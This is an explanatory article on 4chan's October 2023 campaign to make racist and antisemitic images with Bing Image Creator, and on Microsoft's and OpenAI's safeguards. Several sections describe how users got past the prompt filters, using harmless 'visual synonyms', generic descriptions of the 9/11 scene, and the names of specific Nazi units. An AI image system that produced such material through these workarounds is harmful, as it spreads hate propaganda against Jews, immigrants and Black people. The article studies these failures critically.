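# 4chan's use of Bing Image Creator to make racist images, October 2023

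## Bing Image Creator and its filters when DALL-E 3 arrived

In the first days of October 2023, users of the message board 4chan organised threads in which they made racist and antisemitic images with Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's web tool for generating images from text, and urged each other to post the results on other sites. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* was the first report of the campaign. The campaign drew attention because the tool was free, came from one of the world's largest software companies, and had filters meant to block hate speech.

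4chan lets people post anonymously. In late 2023, the Sun Journal called it a long-standing hub for offensive and extremist content, and Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) adds that mass shooters have posted there. Most of the threads ran on the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, or /pol/. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, describes the board as far-right.

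Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator on 21 March 2023. Its launch post, *Create images with your words*, said the tool ran on an advanced version of DALL-E, the text-to-image model made by its partner OpenAI. OpenAI announced the next version, DALL-E 3, on 20 September. A day later, Windows Latest (2023) reported that a handful of Bing accounts already had it, while ChatGPT's paying subscribers had to wait until October. On a Friday night at the end of September, a Bing executive posted that the roll-out should reach every user that evening, according to Neowin's *Bing Image Creator officially supports DALL-E 3*. Microsoft announced the official release to everyone on 3 October in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*. By then, people had made more than a billion images with the tool. Journalists were writing about 4chan's use of it within two days of the release.

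### What DALL-E 3 did better

Earlier text-to-image models tended to ignore words in a prompt (the written request for an image) or their order, or to confuse their meaning. Betker, Goh and colleagues attributed this to the training data in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 3. Text-to-image models learn from pairs of images and captions. Captions from the web are sometimes wrong, and they often name the main subject but leave out the background, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text visible in the picture.

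To remedy this, OpenAI rewrote the captions by machine. The researchers built a captioner, a language model that describes an image from a compressed numerical version of it. They trained it further on long captions that covered the main subject, surroundings, style, colouring and visible text, then ran it on every image in the training set. They trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of 95% synthetic captions and 5% originals, which they included to keep the model from adapting too closely to patterns in the captioner's output.

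On the long version of DrawBench, a set of test prompts, a vision model matched 81.0% of DALL-E 3's images to the right caption, compared with 52.4% for DALL-E 2 and 51.1% for the rival model Stable Diffusion XL. Betker and colleagues caution that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so the figures do not isolate the effect of better captions.

DALL-E 3 also improved lettering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils DALL-E 3 with support for text and typography* pointed out that DALL-E 2 had difficulty producing readable text and that its competitor Midjourney still struggled with it. Bellingcat found that Bing Image Creator now reproduced company logos more faithfully than its rivals did. But 404 Media dates fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos, made with the same tool, to May 2023, before DALL-E 3 arrived.

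These abilities matter for propaganda because the viewer must see at a glance who the villain is, what he is doing and to whom. A picture that swaps the attacker and the victim is useless. Bellingcat judged that DALL-E 3's images could be more convincing than those of competing models and carry more complicated messages. Better composition probably mattered more than better lettering in the 4chan campaign, since the guide that circulated there told users to add captions afterwards, by editing. However, a logo inside the scene can make a picture pass for an official product.

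### OpenAI's safeguards, layer by layer

OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) on 3 October, the day DALL-E 3 became generally available in Bing. A system card describes a system's known risks, how the developer tested for them and what it did about them. This one mostly concerns DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 takes the user's request and writes the prompt that the image model receives.

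OpenAI's safeguards began with the training data, from which it tried to filter the most explicit material, including graphic sex and violence and images of "some hate symbols". Compared with DALL-E 2, it relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied on narrower ones for particular categories, including hateful imagery. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, which biased the model against generating them. A model that has seen few examples of a hate symbol may draw it badly, but it can still produce an antisemitic caricature without one, by combining a type of person, an expression and an act that all appear in innocent photographs. Bing Image Creator could also still draw hate symbols, and in Bellingcat's tests it drew Nazi symbols more consistently than the other models did.

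ChatGPT declines to write image prompts on some sensitive subjects, so DALL-E 3 never receives them. Prompt classifiers, such as OpenAI's existing tool for flagging text that breaks its rules, check the messages between the user and the chatbot, and a flagged message also leads to a refusal. Blocklists trigger a refusal when a prompt contains a listed word. OpenAI compiled them from its experience with DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and early users' results.

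ChatGPT also rewrites the prompts it accepts. It removes the names of public figures, makes branded objects generic and adds attributes to people the user didn't describe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "a stealth moderation system", which seems fair, since the user still gets a picture, but not the one they asked for.

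The last filter is the output classifier, a model that inspects the finished image and can withhold it. OpenAI gives the most detail about its classifier for "racy" images, meaning nudity and sexual content. It combines CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image into numbers representing its content, with a small second model that computes a safety score from those numbers. The first version did badly on images in which only a small area was offensive. It caught 1.6% of a test set of 64 hard images, many of which were of this kind. OpenAI then cleaned up the training labels, pasted pieces of racy images into harmless ones to teach the classifier to detect small regions, and scored three crops of each image instead of one. The detection rate rose to 78.1%. OpenAI also built an output classifier for public figures, but it described none for hateful images.

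Checking the picture matters because the wording of a prompt doesn't reliably predict what the picture will show. Testers of early versions of DALL-E 3 got it to produce unwanted content by using what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words that produce the same picture as forbidden ones. OpenAI's example is "red liquid" in place of "blood". A prompt filter, which checks the words of a request before an image is made, cannot handle this well. A blocklist that banned "red liquid" would also refuse someone who wanted a picture of cranberry juice. Refusing harmless requests because a filter is too strict is called over-blocking. OpenAI wrote that visual synonyms point to a weakness of input classifiers and show the need for several layers of protection. Its testers also got pictures of public figures by hinting at who the person was without giving a name.

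DALL-E 3's chief improvement was that it rendered long descriptions more faithfully. This probably made the problem worse, though OpenAI did not say so, because it gave users more ways to describe a forbidden thing without naming it. Microsoft was also encouraging Bing users to put as much detail as they could into their prompts.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's internal evaluations covered four areas:

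- demographic bias, in particular how the system fills in the race and gender of people whom a prompt leaves undescribed;
- racy imagery, and whether the output classifier recognises it;
- racy or borderline racy imagery that the user had not asked for;
- public figures.

Hateful imagery was not on the list. OpenAI's testers did look at a wider range of risks, including disinformation and "bias and representation", but the published discussion of bias covers the model's own tendencies, such as drawing people as young, white and female. It does not cover users who set out to make degrading pictures of an ethnic group. OpenAI may well have tested for such misuse without publishing the results, given that it had filtered the training data with hateful imagery in mind. The card contains no figure for how often DALL-E 3 produced hateful images, before or after the safeguards.

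OpenAI tested the launch version of DALL-E 3 on 500 prompts from its early trial that it knew were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image-generation component, which includes the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% of the prompts produced a public figure, and the rest, a little over a third, produced images without one.

More than half of the refusals in that test came from ChatGPT. A product that runs DALL-E 3 without ChatGPT in front of it would lose those refusals. It would also lose ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts, which probably explains some of the harmless pictures. Bing Image Creator appears to be such a product, but this is a loose inference, because Microsoft did not publish Bing's set-up in any detail and could have built equivalents. Other layers would also have stopped some of the prompts that ChatGPT refused first,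 so these numbers don't give a leak rate for Bing. But OpenAI, whose testers used DALL-E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the API, which lets other software call the model directly, noted that the safeguards sometimes differed and could lead to different results.

People could use Bing Image Creator on its own web page or through Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A February 2024 version of Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* says that the chatbot might use its language model to add detail to an ambiguous prompt, which is similar to ChatGPT's rewriting. Microsoft listed this among its measures against risks and misuse, but the only purpose it gave was to help users get the response they wanted. It is unknown whether anything similar happened to prompts on the tool's own page in October 2023.

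### What Microsoft put around the model

When Bellingcat asked about the 4chan images, an OpenAI spokesperson said that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3." Microsoft's statements mostly support this. At the March launch, Microsoft had said that the tool incorporated OpenAI's safeguards "plus additional protections", which suggests that Microsoft added its own safeguards to a shared set. In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint review process followed by its own independent safety review of the model as part of a finished product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) states that product teams building on a ready-made generative model must identify, measure and manage the risks themselves. By its own rules, then, Microsoft was responsible for preventing Bing from producing hateful images, even though OpenAI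 had made the model.

Users saw two kinds of message when Bing's filters blocked an image. Some prompts produced only a content warning, and Bellingcat's experiments suggested that a fixed list of keywords triggered it. For other prompts, Bing started to generate a picture but then withheld it, with a notice that it had detected unsafe content. In OpenAI's terms, these filters look like a blocklist and an output classifier. Bellingcat found both easy to get around.

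In a transparency report filed in the European Union for 25 August to 30 September 2023, Microsoft stated that Bing applied classifiers and content filters to prompts, including those for Image Creator, to catch hateful content, among other things. Microsoft said it tracked how often these measures blocked too little or too much, but it gave no figures. In a later EU filing on the second half of the year, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), it added that users who repeatedly tried to produce prohibited content could have their accounts suspended.

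Microsoft's content policy for Bing Image Creator forbids content that "attacks, denigrates, intimidates, degrades, targets, or excludes" people based on traits such as race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. It also forbids images that depict an act of terrorism or support a terrorist organisation, and deceptive content that is likely to harm the public interest. The policy is undated, but its clause on terrorism matches the wording Bellingcat quoted in October 2023, so the ban on hate speech was very probably in force then too.

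Microsoft had few ways to enforce this policy other than the filters. Bing gives users no way to share content with each other, as Microsoft told the EU, so there were no posts for a moderator to take down. Microsoft also had no control over a picture once someone had saved it. Every image carried an invisible watermark with the time and date of its creation, which can confirm that a picture came from an AI tool but can't stop anyone from posting it. The remaining option was to act against the user's account, and people on 4chan knew about this. Media Matters found threads warning newcomers to be careful because certain words would "eventually time you out".

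## The 4chan threads and the images they produced

### The first week

The first images that drew attention to the new Bing Image Creator were jokes in bad taste. On 30 September 2023, a Twitter user posted a picture of the cartoon characters Tom and Jerry aboard a plane during the 9/11 attacks, the earliest example in Know Your Meme's *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023). On the same day, before any journalist had reported a campaign, a user of 4chan's animal board started a thread of Image Creator pictures of monstrous pit bulls menacing toddlers. Similar threads followed on the video game board and on /pol/, according to Know Your Meme's *Bing Image Creator*.

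On 3 October, another Twitter user posted an image of two characters from the Japanese series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* flying a plane towards the Twin Towers, and thanked Microsoft Bing. Others replied with their own images of pilots. Samantha Cole, a journalist at 404 Media, saw the post and tried the same thing. Her report, *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, appeared on 4 October. It showed that Bing would draw children's characters carrying out the attacks, even though Microsoft filtered requests for violence, terrorism and hate speech. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, Cole wrote that she had made about 50 such images and was using one as her desktop background.

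404 Media reported on the separate 4chan campaign on 5 October. The first image in a guide that 4chan users were sharing seemed to use the same trick as the cartoons, but with an Orthodox Jewish man in the cockpit. On 6 October, Bellingcat published its own investigation, for which it had read the threads and tested the tool.

In *Propaganda for Fun*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that monitors antisemitism, dates the first 4chan threads promoting AI images for "memetic warfare" slightly earlier, to around September 2023. The dates are compatible because the ADL was describing threads about AI image generators in general, and Bing users were already getting DALL-E 3 in the last days of that month.

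### How the threads worked

Most of the threads belonged to a series called Memetic Warfare General, tagged /mwg/. On 4chan, a "general" is a thread on a fixed theme that users keep restarting because the site deletes old threads, usually within hours. *Generally Curious* (Jokubauskaitė and Peeters, 2020) identified 329 such series on /pol/ and explains that a thread there normally stops returning to the top of the board after 300 replies. Anyone can then continue the conversation by opening a new thread and pasting in much the same opening text, and almost everyone posts as "Anonymous". *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) attributed the text to a Canadian user who claimed to be a "General of the Memetic Warfare", but this looks like a misreading of the thread's name.

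The opening text invited people to make "propaganda for fun" and linked to Bing Image Creator. It allowed any program, including Photoshop or Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can download and run themselves. But it said that most people were using DALL-E 3 and labelled the Bing link the "QUICK METHOD", as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The promise, and perils, of generative AI’s visual realm*. Other links led to guides on writing propaganda and a document on getting around Bing's refusals, which Kaplan (2023) described in *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other “propaganda”* for Media Matters.

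The visual guide compared "good" and "bad" AI memes. Its makers wanted memes to be funny, provocative and easy to understand, with a "redpilling message". In far-right slang, redpilling people means winning them over to far-right beliefs. The guide's makers instructed users to generate an image, add a caption that made it look like part of a political campaign, and post it on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. 404 Media also saw some of the images on a TikTok account that later disappeared.

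Whether or not the guide's makers intended this, adding the caption by hand bypassed Bing's filters, which could check only the prompt and the picture. The caption could then turn an ambiguous picture into a hateful one.

404 Media called this a coordinated campaign, which is fair if "coordinated" means that people followed shared instructions. Many threads had the same opening text, guides and link to Bing. *From Memes to Mainstream* (Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner, 2024) found that users had pasted one tutorial into /mwg/ threads at least 500 times. But none of the reporting identified a leader, a membership or a division of tasks. Users decided for themselves what to make and where to post it. They shared their results in the replies, and according to the ADL this produced dozens of new memes per thread.

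The material also spread without direction from /pol/. The guide appeared on a board of 8kun, another anonymous forum, and Theodore Beale, a white supremacist science fiction writer who uses the name Vox Day, promoted it on his website. The ADL warns that not every hateful AI image from this period came from the 4chan campaign, since similar ones appeared on X (formerly Twitter), Instagram, TikTok and Telegram. Some came from accounts that posted only such images.

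Bellingcat produced the only early figure for the size of the activity. It searched 4plebs, an archive of 4chan posts, and found 254 posts on /pol/ since 1 October that mentioned Image Creator's web address. This shows that people on the board were sharing the tool within days of its release, but the figure counts posts, not images or people. One person who restarted the general thread five times with the link in its opening text would add five posts to the total, while a hundred images in the replies might add none. The search would also have picked up posts that mentioned the tool for other reasons, and it left out 4chan's other boards. The figure also does not measure how many people saw the images elsewhere.

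### What the images showed

Many of the images were photorealistic antisemitic caricatures. Besides the 9/11 image, Bellingcat found pictures of Orthodox Jewish men preparing to eat a baby and carrying migrants across the US border. These illustrated old conspiracy theories. The baby recalls the medieval blood libel, and the migrants refer to the "Great Replacement", the claim, in this version, that Jews are bringing in migrants to replace white people.

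Other images targeted immigrants and Black people. One of the guide's examples of an effective meme showed immigrant men of colour with knives chasing a white woman, with a Scandinavian flag in the background. Vice described a similar picture of Black men chasing a white woman, and wrote that a small change of wording had got it past the filters. Another of the guide's examples showed Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character popular on 4chan, crying as someone forced him to take a vaccine at gunpoint. Most of these scenes required several figures to interact in specific ways, which DALL-E 3 was good at depicting.

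One user got Bing to produce a realistic poster for an invented Pixar film about the Holocaust. It showed a smiling cartoon Hitler in front of starving and dying concentration camp prisoners, and carried the logos of Pixar and its parent company, Disney. Such posters became a lasting format. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, found a Pixar-style antisemitic parody among AI images from April to July 2024.

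The children's style suited the makers because it let them present the material as a joke. Cauberghs argues that extremists use humour to make hate more accessible to people who would be put off by open hate speech. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner similarly thought the posters' "black comedy" appealed to a broad audience. Someone who shares such a picture can say they only found it funny or shocking. The format also met the guide's requirement that a meme be easy to understand, since nearly everyone knows what a Pixar poster looks like.

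An accurate logo made the imitation more convincing. With a garbled one, the poster would have looked like an amateur's parody, and much of the joke came from the clash between the cheerful brand and the subject. The logo also involved Disney, and Vice wrote that trolls might use such images to force companies like Disney into a direct confrontation with Microsoft.

This explains why the makers liked the format, but it doesn't show that it influenced viewers. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner cite research in which repeated exposure to hate speech dulled people's reactions and increased prejudice, which makes their worry plausible. They did not test whether a cartoon poster has a stronger effect than a crude drawing.

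### Bellingcat's tests

Bellingcat tested which prompts Bing Image Creator would block. The tool refused requests that contained "Hitler", "Auschwitz" or "torture". It also consistently refused the word "Nazi", but often produced images when the prompt named a particular Nazi military unit instead. It rejected the names of some concentration camps, including the largest, but often accepted the names of others, as one would expect if the filter used a list of the best-known examples. Simple prompts also produced images of terrorist groups such as Islamic State, seemingly in breach of Microsoft's content policy.

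The investigators then gave the same prompts to three other image generators: Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. In one test, they asked for Winnie-the-Pooh as a Nazi commander visiting a concentration camp. Neither Bing nor the other three refused. Midjourney, unlike Bing, seemed particularly good at keeping Nazi symbols out of its pictures, and one 4chan user complained on /pol/ about how "censored" it had become.

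Another prompt described Pooh as a militant, with a kneeling prisoner and a flag. It named no terrorist group, but Bing reproduced the look of an Islamic State execution. Bing followed the description except in one image, where it swapped the roles of Pooh and the prisoner. The other models followed the prompt less closely. In some of their images nobody was kneeling, and in one the flag read "Pooh". When Bellingcat asked Bing to add a bag of Doritos and display the logo prominently, the tool also put the brand on the flag and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

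These results do not show that Bing had the weakest filters of the four, because the other models did not refuse the request in the execution test either. Their pictures were less usable because they were worse at composing a scene. Midjourney's handling of Nazi symbols is better evidence of a difference in safety, although Bellingcat couldn't tell whether it came from a filter or from the model's training. The tests were also small. Bellingcat published representative images and wrote that prompts "often" worked, but it gave no refusal rates. The safest reading is that Bing combined the most capable model with filters that were easy to avoid, so propagandists who got past the filters could make more useful images.

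### Why a word filter missed the cartoon hijackers

The cartoon images show most clearly that a word filter cannot block an offensive scene described in harmless words. Bing rejected prompts that mentioned 9/11, the Twin Towers or terrorism. Cole got around this by describing the scene in general terms, as a character, an aircraft and some tall buildings, which avoided every word on the blocklist. Each element was harmless on its own, but the images were offensive because they showed the plane heading for the buildings.

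Kotaku (2023) pointed out that the resulting image literally shows only Kirby, a round pink video game character, in a plane near some generic skyscrapers. Viewers connect it to the September 11 attacks from memory. The model may have contributed to that connection. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft’s Bing AI creates images of Mickey, Kirby and more* reports that the buildings resembled the World Trade Center even though Cole had not specified New York. If so, the model had learned from its training images to associate a plane flying at two towers with the World Trade Center, an association the filter in front of it lacked.

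This is harder to fix than visual synonyms, where a harmless phrase stands in for a forbidden word and a company can add that phrase to its blocklist. Here there is no such phrase to add, so Microsoft would have had to ban planes or skyscrapers, which would also have blocked harmless images such as travel posters. An output classifier could have helped only if someone had trained it to recognise this particular arrangement, since the picture contains no blood, weapon or hate symbol. By 6 October Microsoft was blocking prompts linked to the Twin Towers, as Walia (2023) reported in *Controversial creation*, but a rule about planes and towers does not cover other scenes that people recognise without being told what they show.

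The guide's version added another element that was harmless on its own, a man in Orthodox Jewish dress, which turned a tasteless joke into an accusation that Jews carried out the attacks. A filter for the 9/11 scene would have caught both pictures, but to detect the antisemitism, a filter would have had to recognise the scene, the man's religion and the conspiracy theory that connects them.

Newer moderation systems still have trouble detecting harm that arises only when harmless elements are combined. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) combined individually safe images into harmful sets and found that OpenAI's moderation tool caught 16% of the sets, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71%.

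### What AI added to older tools

Some people thought the reaction was excessive. On the day of the first report, the technology writer Ben Werdmuller wrote that "you could draw a picture of this in Photoshop, too" (*Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, 2023). According to Vice, Elon Musk and the investor Mike Solana went further and dismissed the concerns as more or less invented by journalists.

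Determined propagandists did not need Microsoft's tool to make racist images. Photoshop has no content filter, and racists made antisemitic memes long before 2023. They could also have used Stable Diffusion, an image generator available since 2022. A TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database described it at the time as an uncensored model that ran on off-the-shelf hardware. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion with harmful prompts and found no refusals.

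According to the ADL, AI tools made the work much easier by changing its "speed, scale and skill". The images take far less time to make, people around the world can contribute, and no one needs artistic training. The Sun Journal argued that creating a complex image from scratch in seconds, from a few lines of text, was different from using earlier digital tools to make extremist images. It quoted Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who said that producing and spreading extremist material had never cost less. Cauberghs stressed that a user could make endless variations of one image, which might overwhelm a social network's human moderators.

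Generated pictures can also stand in for evidence that doesn't exist. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) found that far-right users illustrated their claims with AI-generated scenes, such as crimes by migrants, for which real images might not exist. Photoshop can do this too, but the user needs suitable photographs and some skill in combining them.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. By scale, the ADL means crowdsourcing, which depends more on 4chan than on AI, because users of an anonymous board could collect edited photographs in the same way. Nobody counted how many racist images /pol/ users made before and after DALL-E 3 arrived, so the claims about volume are inferences. Ahmed and the ADL also campaign against online hate, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

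The best evidence that Bing mattered comes from the threads. Their users had Photoshop and Stable Diffusion, and the opening text mentioned both, but it still recommended Bing to newcomers as the quick method, despite the refusals and the risk of losing an account. According to Kaplan, one document in the threads even expressed the hope of collecting enough of the images to make such memes at home "without relying on Bing". People who already had an equally good tool without filters would have had no reason to want this. Bellingcat's tests suggest that Stable Diffusion was not such a tool, because it accepted the requests but often got the scene wrong.

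Without Bing, there would still have been racist images, but probably fewer and cruder ones, made by fewer people. That difference makes Microsoft partly responsible. Vice accepted that racists will use whatever tools they have, but compared the situation to selling guns without safeties.

Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, told Vice that the question to ask is who, if anyone, is harmed. She saw little harm in silly, non-photorealistic pictures for people who had looked for them, but more in repeatedly exposing people to violent images they had not sought. By that standard, Cole's Kirby image was harmless while it stayed on her computer. The 4chan users, however, were making photorealistic images and wanted strangers to see them.

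## Microsoft's filter changes and their side effects

### The first statements and the Twin Towers block

Microsoft answered the first reports with short statements that promised improvements but named no specific change. When The Verge asked about the cartoon 9/11 images, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, said the company planned to improve its systems "to help prevent the creation of harmful content", according to AIPressRoom, a newsletter that reposted the article. She added that some people were using the technology in unintended ways, so Microsoft was putting "guardrails and filters" in place. Bellingcat received the same sentence about guardrails when it asked about antisemitic propaganda.

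Microsoft's reply to Ars Technica came closer to addressing the 4chan campaign. In a statement Media Matters later quoted, a spokesperson said the company was "investigating these reports" and would act "as needed" under its content policy. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it prioritised safety and had taken steps to limit what DALL-E produced. Neither company mentioned 4chan in the remarks these outlets quoted.

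Some writers at The Verge were at first able to make pictures of Nintendo's Mario flying a plane, with the Twin Towers outside the cockpit. When a colleague tried it after contacting Microsoft, Bing blocked the term "twin towers". The block looks like a response to the enquiry, but it may have been older. Kotaku, writing at about the same time, listed "Twin Towers" among the terms that Microsoft already banned, and The Verge's writers could have made their pictures without naming the buildings.

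Regardless of when Microsoft added the term to its filter, users could still get around the block by rewording their prompts. Kotaku doubted that Microsoft could stop people who were determined to make such images.

### Harmless requests refused

By the weekend of 7 and 8 October, users were complaining that the filters blocked too much. Jez Corden, managing editor of the news site Windows Central, found that Bing refused to draw a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer. A Reddit user got a violation message for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator* (2023). Demand for DALL-E 3 was very high that week, so some of the complaints may reflect the number of new users. But the filters had also changed, since Bing now refused to make the kind of cartoonish zombie pictures Corden had made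 the week before.

PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023) collected more cases. One user asked for people dancing on a cake and got a woman in a ballerina dress standing next to one. The user then described that picture in a new prompt, and Bing refused it. If the filters did not change between the two requests, the prompt filter was stricter than the image filter.

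Bing Image Creator had a "surprise me" button for generating a random image, but it sometimes made the image and then immediately blocked it. Windows Central reproduced this and found that it happened about a third of the time, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI’s Image Creator*. The fraction is probably a rough impression from repeated clicking, but even a much lower one would be odd because Microsoft itself supplied the prompts.

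These cases suggest that Microsoft had tightened more than its blocklist. No word in the cat prompt is an obvious one to ban, so a classifier that scores the whole request is a more likely cause. The "surprise me" images failed after Bing had generated them, so the output classifier probably blocked them.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Windows and Microsoft's web products, replied to a complaint on 8 October: "Hmm. This is weird - checking". On 11 October he wrote that Microsoft had received some reports and was "improving the moderation system", as Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* (2023) reported. In March, when the newly launched tool was so strict that the word "Bing" alone set off a warning, he had said Microsoft knew the tool was "overly restrictive" and "had to be on the safe side at launch". Neowin concluded that the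 strictness was deliberate in March and accidental in October. But Microsoft may have tightened the filters on purpose in October without foreseeing how much they would catch.

No source confirms that Microsoft tightened its filters because of 4chan. Windows Central, TechRadar and PetaPixel connected the change to the pictures of Mickey Mouse carrying out the 9/11 attacks, and none mentioned the campaign on /pol/. TechRadar offered the connection as a guess, while PetaPixel stated it as fact without confirmation from Microsoft. The timing fits either explanation, because 404 Media published its reports on the cartoons and on the 4chan threads a day apart.

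### Why a stricter filter refuses so many harmless requests

Hateful prompts are probably a small share of what people type into an image generator, so over-blocking is hard to avoid. The table compares two filters on a hypothetical million prompts, 1,000 of them hateful. The figures are invented for illustration because Microsoft has not published Bing's real rates.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
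|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful prompts caught | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless prompts refused | 1% | 5% |
| Hateful prompts stopped | 900 | 990 |
| Hateful prompts let through | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 9,990 | 49,950 |

The looser filter refuses only one harmless prompt in a hundred, but that is still about eleven harmless prompts for every hateful one it stops. The stricter filter stops 90 more hateful prompts and refuses almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 444 for each additional hateful prompt stopped. A company might still accept that many wrong refusals if the images were harmful enough, but they affect customers, who complain in public, as they did in October.

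The table also makes the stricter filter look more effective than it is, because it counts prompts rather than people. Someone who wants a picture of a cat in boots may give up after one refusal, but someone following a guide to making propaganda will reword the request and try again. Microsoft currently lets each user enter up to 200 prompts a day. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the stricter filter, a person who used all 200 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same wording will tend to fail again and a user who learns from each refusal will improve their chances. In either case, the user needs only one success, because anyone can then copy the picture.

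Suspending accounts works better against persistent users than a stricter filter does, because it limits how many times they can try. However, it relies on the same error-prone filters to identify who has broken the rules. PetaPixel described a user who lost access after making a series of pictures that looked strange but not offensive.

### The ban on "Disney" and the partnership with Tech Against Terrorism

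In mid-November 2023, Microsoft briefly banned the word "Disney" from prompts. Users had been making fake Disney posters for months, and one about the Holocaust had gone viral in October after first spreading on 4chan. 404 Media compared Microsoft's use of keyword bans against copyright infringement to a game of whack-a-mole.

The ban seems to have been aimed more at logos than at hateful images. *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, treats the matter as one of trademarks and copyright, and lists an Ars Technica headline according to which the posters had forced Microsoft to alter the tool. Banning a company's name is a reasonable way to protect its brand but a weak defence against antisemitism, because a propagandist can leave out the logo or paste it in later. The ban also blocks harmless requests, such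 as a parent's request for a Disney-style birthday card.

Blocking names one at a time also produces arbitrary results. 404 Media found that Bing blocked images of Julius Caesar but allowed images of Caligula and Nero, whose histories are much more violent. It also blocked images of Hitler, Stalin, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but allowed images of Genghis Khan.

Also in November, Microsoft announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services. The partnership's aim, as quoted by Media Matters, was to combat the use of digital platforms to spread AI-generated "violent extremist content." It dealt with images after they had left Bing, which the filters could not do. But much of the material on /pol/, such as a caricature of Jews leading migrants over a border, might not count as violent extremist content.

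The threads continued meanwhile. Media Matters found that 4chan users had shared the link to Bing's image generator hundreds of times, drawing more than 100,000 replies in total. Many of the replies contained what looked like an AI image. The count starts with the release of DALL-E 3, so it doesn't show whether activity fell after Microsoft tightened the filters. However, many of the images seemed designed to inflame opinion about the conflict in Israel and Gaza, which began on 7 October. Users must have made these after the first news reports, and probably made some of them during the weeks when Bing was refusing requests for pictures of cats in cowboy hats.

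### Later tests

In December 2023, the Washington Post showed that Bing would still produce images of extreme violence. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, the artist Josh McDuffie had designed a prompt to get around the safeguards, and the tool used it to generate images of the "mangled heads" of political figures and members of ethnic minorities. Geoffrey Fowler, who investigated the images for the Post, said Microsoft did not respond about them until he asked as a journalist. The AI Incident Database lists his report in the same entry as the one from Media Matters.

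This failure is harder to excuse than the failure to block the cartoon hijackers, because a mangled head is gruesome even without context, and Microsoft's content policy forbids graphic violence and gore. An output classifier should be able to recognise such an image however innocently the user worded the prompt. Microsoft's slow response was a separate failure. Users can keep finding new ways past a filter by rewording their prompts, so Microsoft depended on people to report them.

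In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones publicly warned about images he had made with Copilot, Microsoft's brand for its AI tools by then. They included demons and monsters alongside terms related to abortion rights. Nover reports in *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* that CNBC replicated the results, so they did not depend on one employee's account or skill. They are not evidence about racist propaganda in particular, but they suggest that the filters still had wide gaps after five months of changes.

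Over-blocking also continued. In December 2024, Windows Latest (2024) tried several prompts and found that Bing restricted the phrase "short black hair", and apparently other terms that the system could connect with race or colour. The test was small, and the site could only guess that Microsoft had made the filter more sensitive to words that might appear in a racist prompt, so that it was now blocking ordinary descriptions of people's looks.

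### The tool in 2026

Bing Image Creator no longer runs on DALL-E 3 by default. OpenAI scheduled the model to be discontinued on 12 May 2026, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*, and a Microsoft banner told the tool's users that DALL-E 3 would retire "in the coming weeks". In July, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* announced that the company's own MAI Image 2.5 had become the default for making and editing images in Bing.

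Microsoft's pages are slightly inconsistent, probably because the company had not fully updated the tool's help page. In August 2026 that page still listed DALL-E 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash as options, and assigned all editing to GPT-4o. In November Microsoft released a newer model, MAI Image 2.7, as part of an effort to replace other companies' models with cheaper ones of its own (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite*, 2026). It is unclear whether Bing Image Creator uses this model.

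With the change to an in-house model, Microsoft no longer shares responsibility for the safeguards with OpenAI. It controls every layer, from the training data to the user's account. Microsoft describes the data behind its MAI models as "clean, traceable, enterprise-grade", which sounds more like a promise about where the data came from than about hateful imagery.

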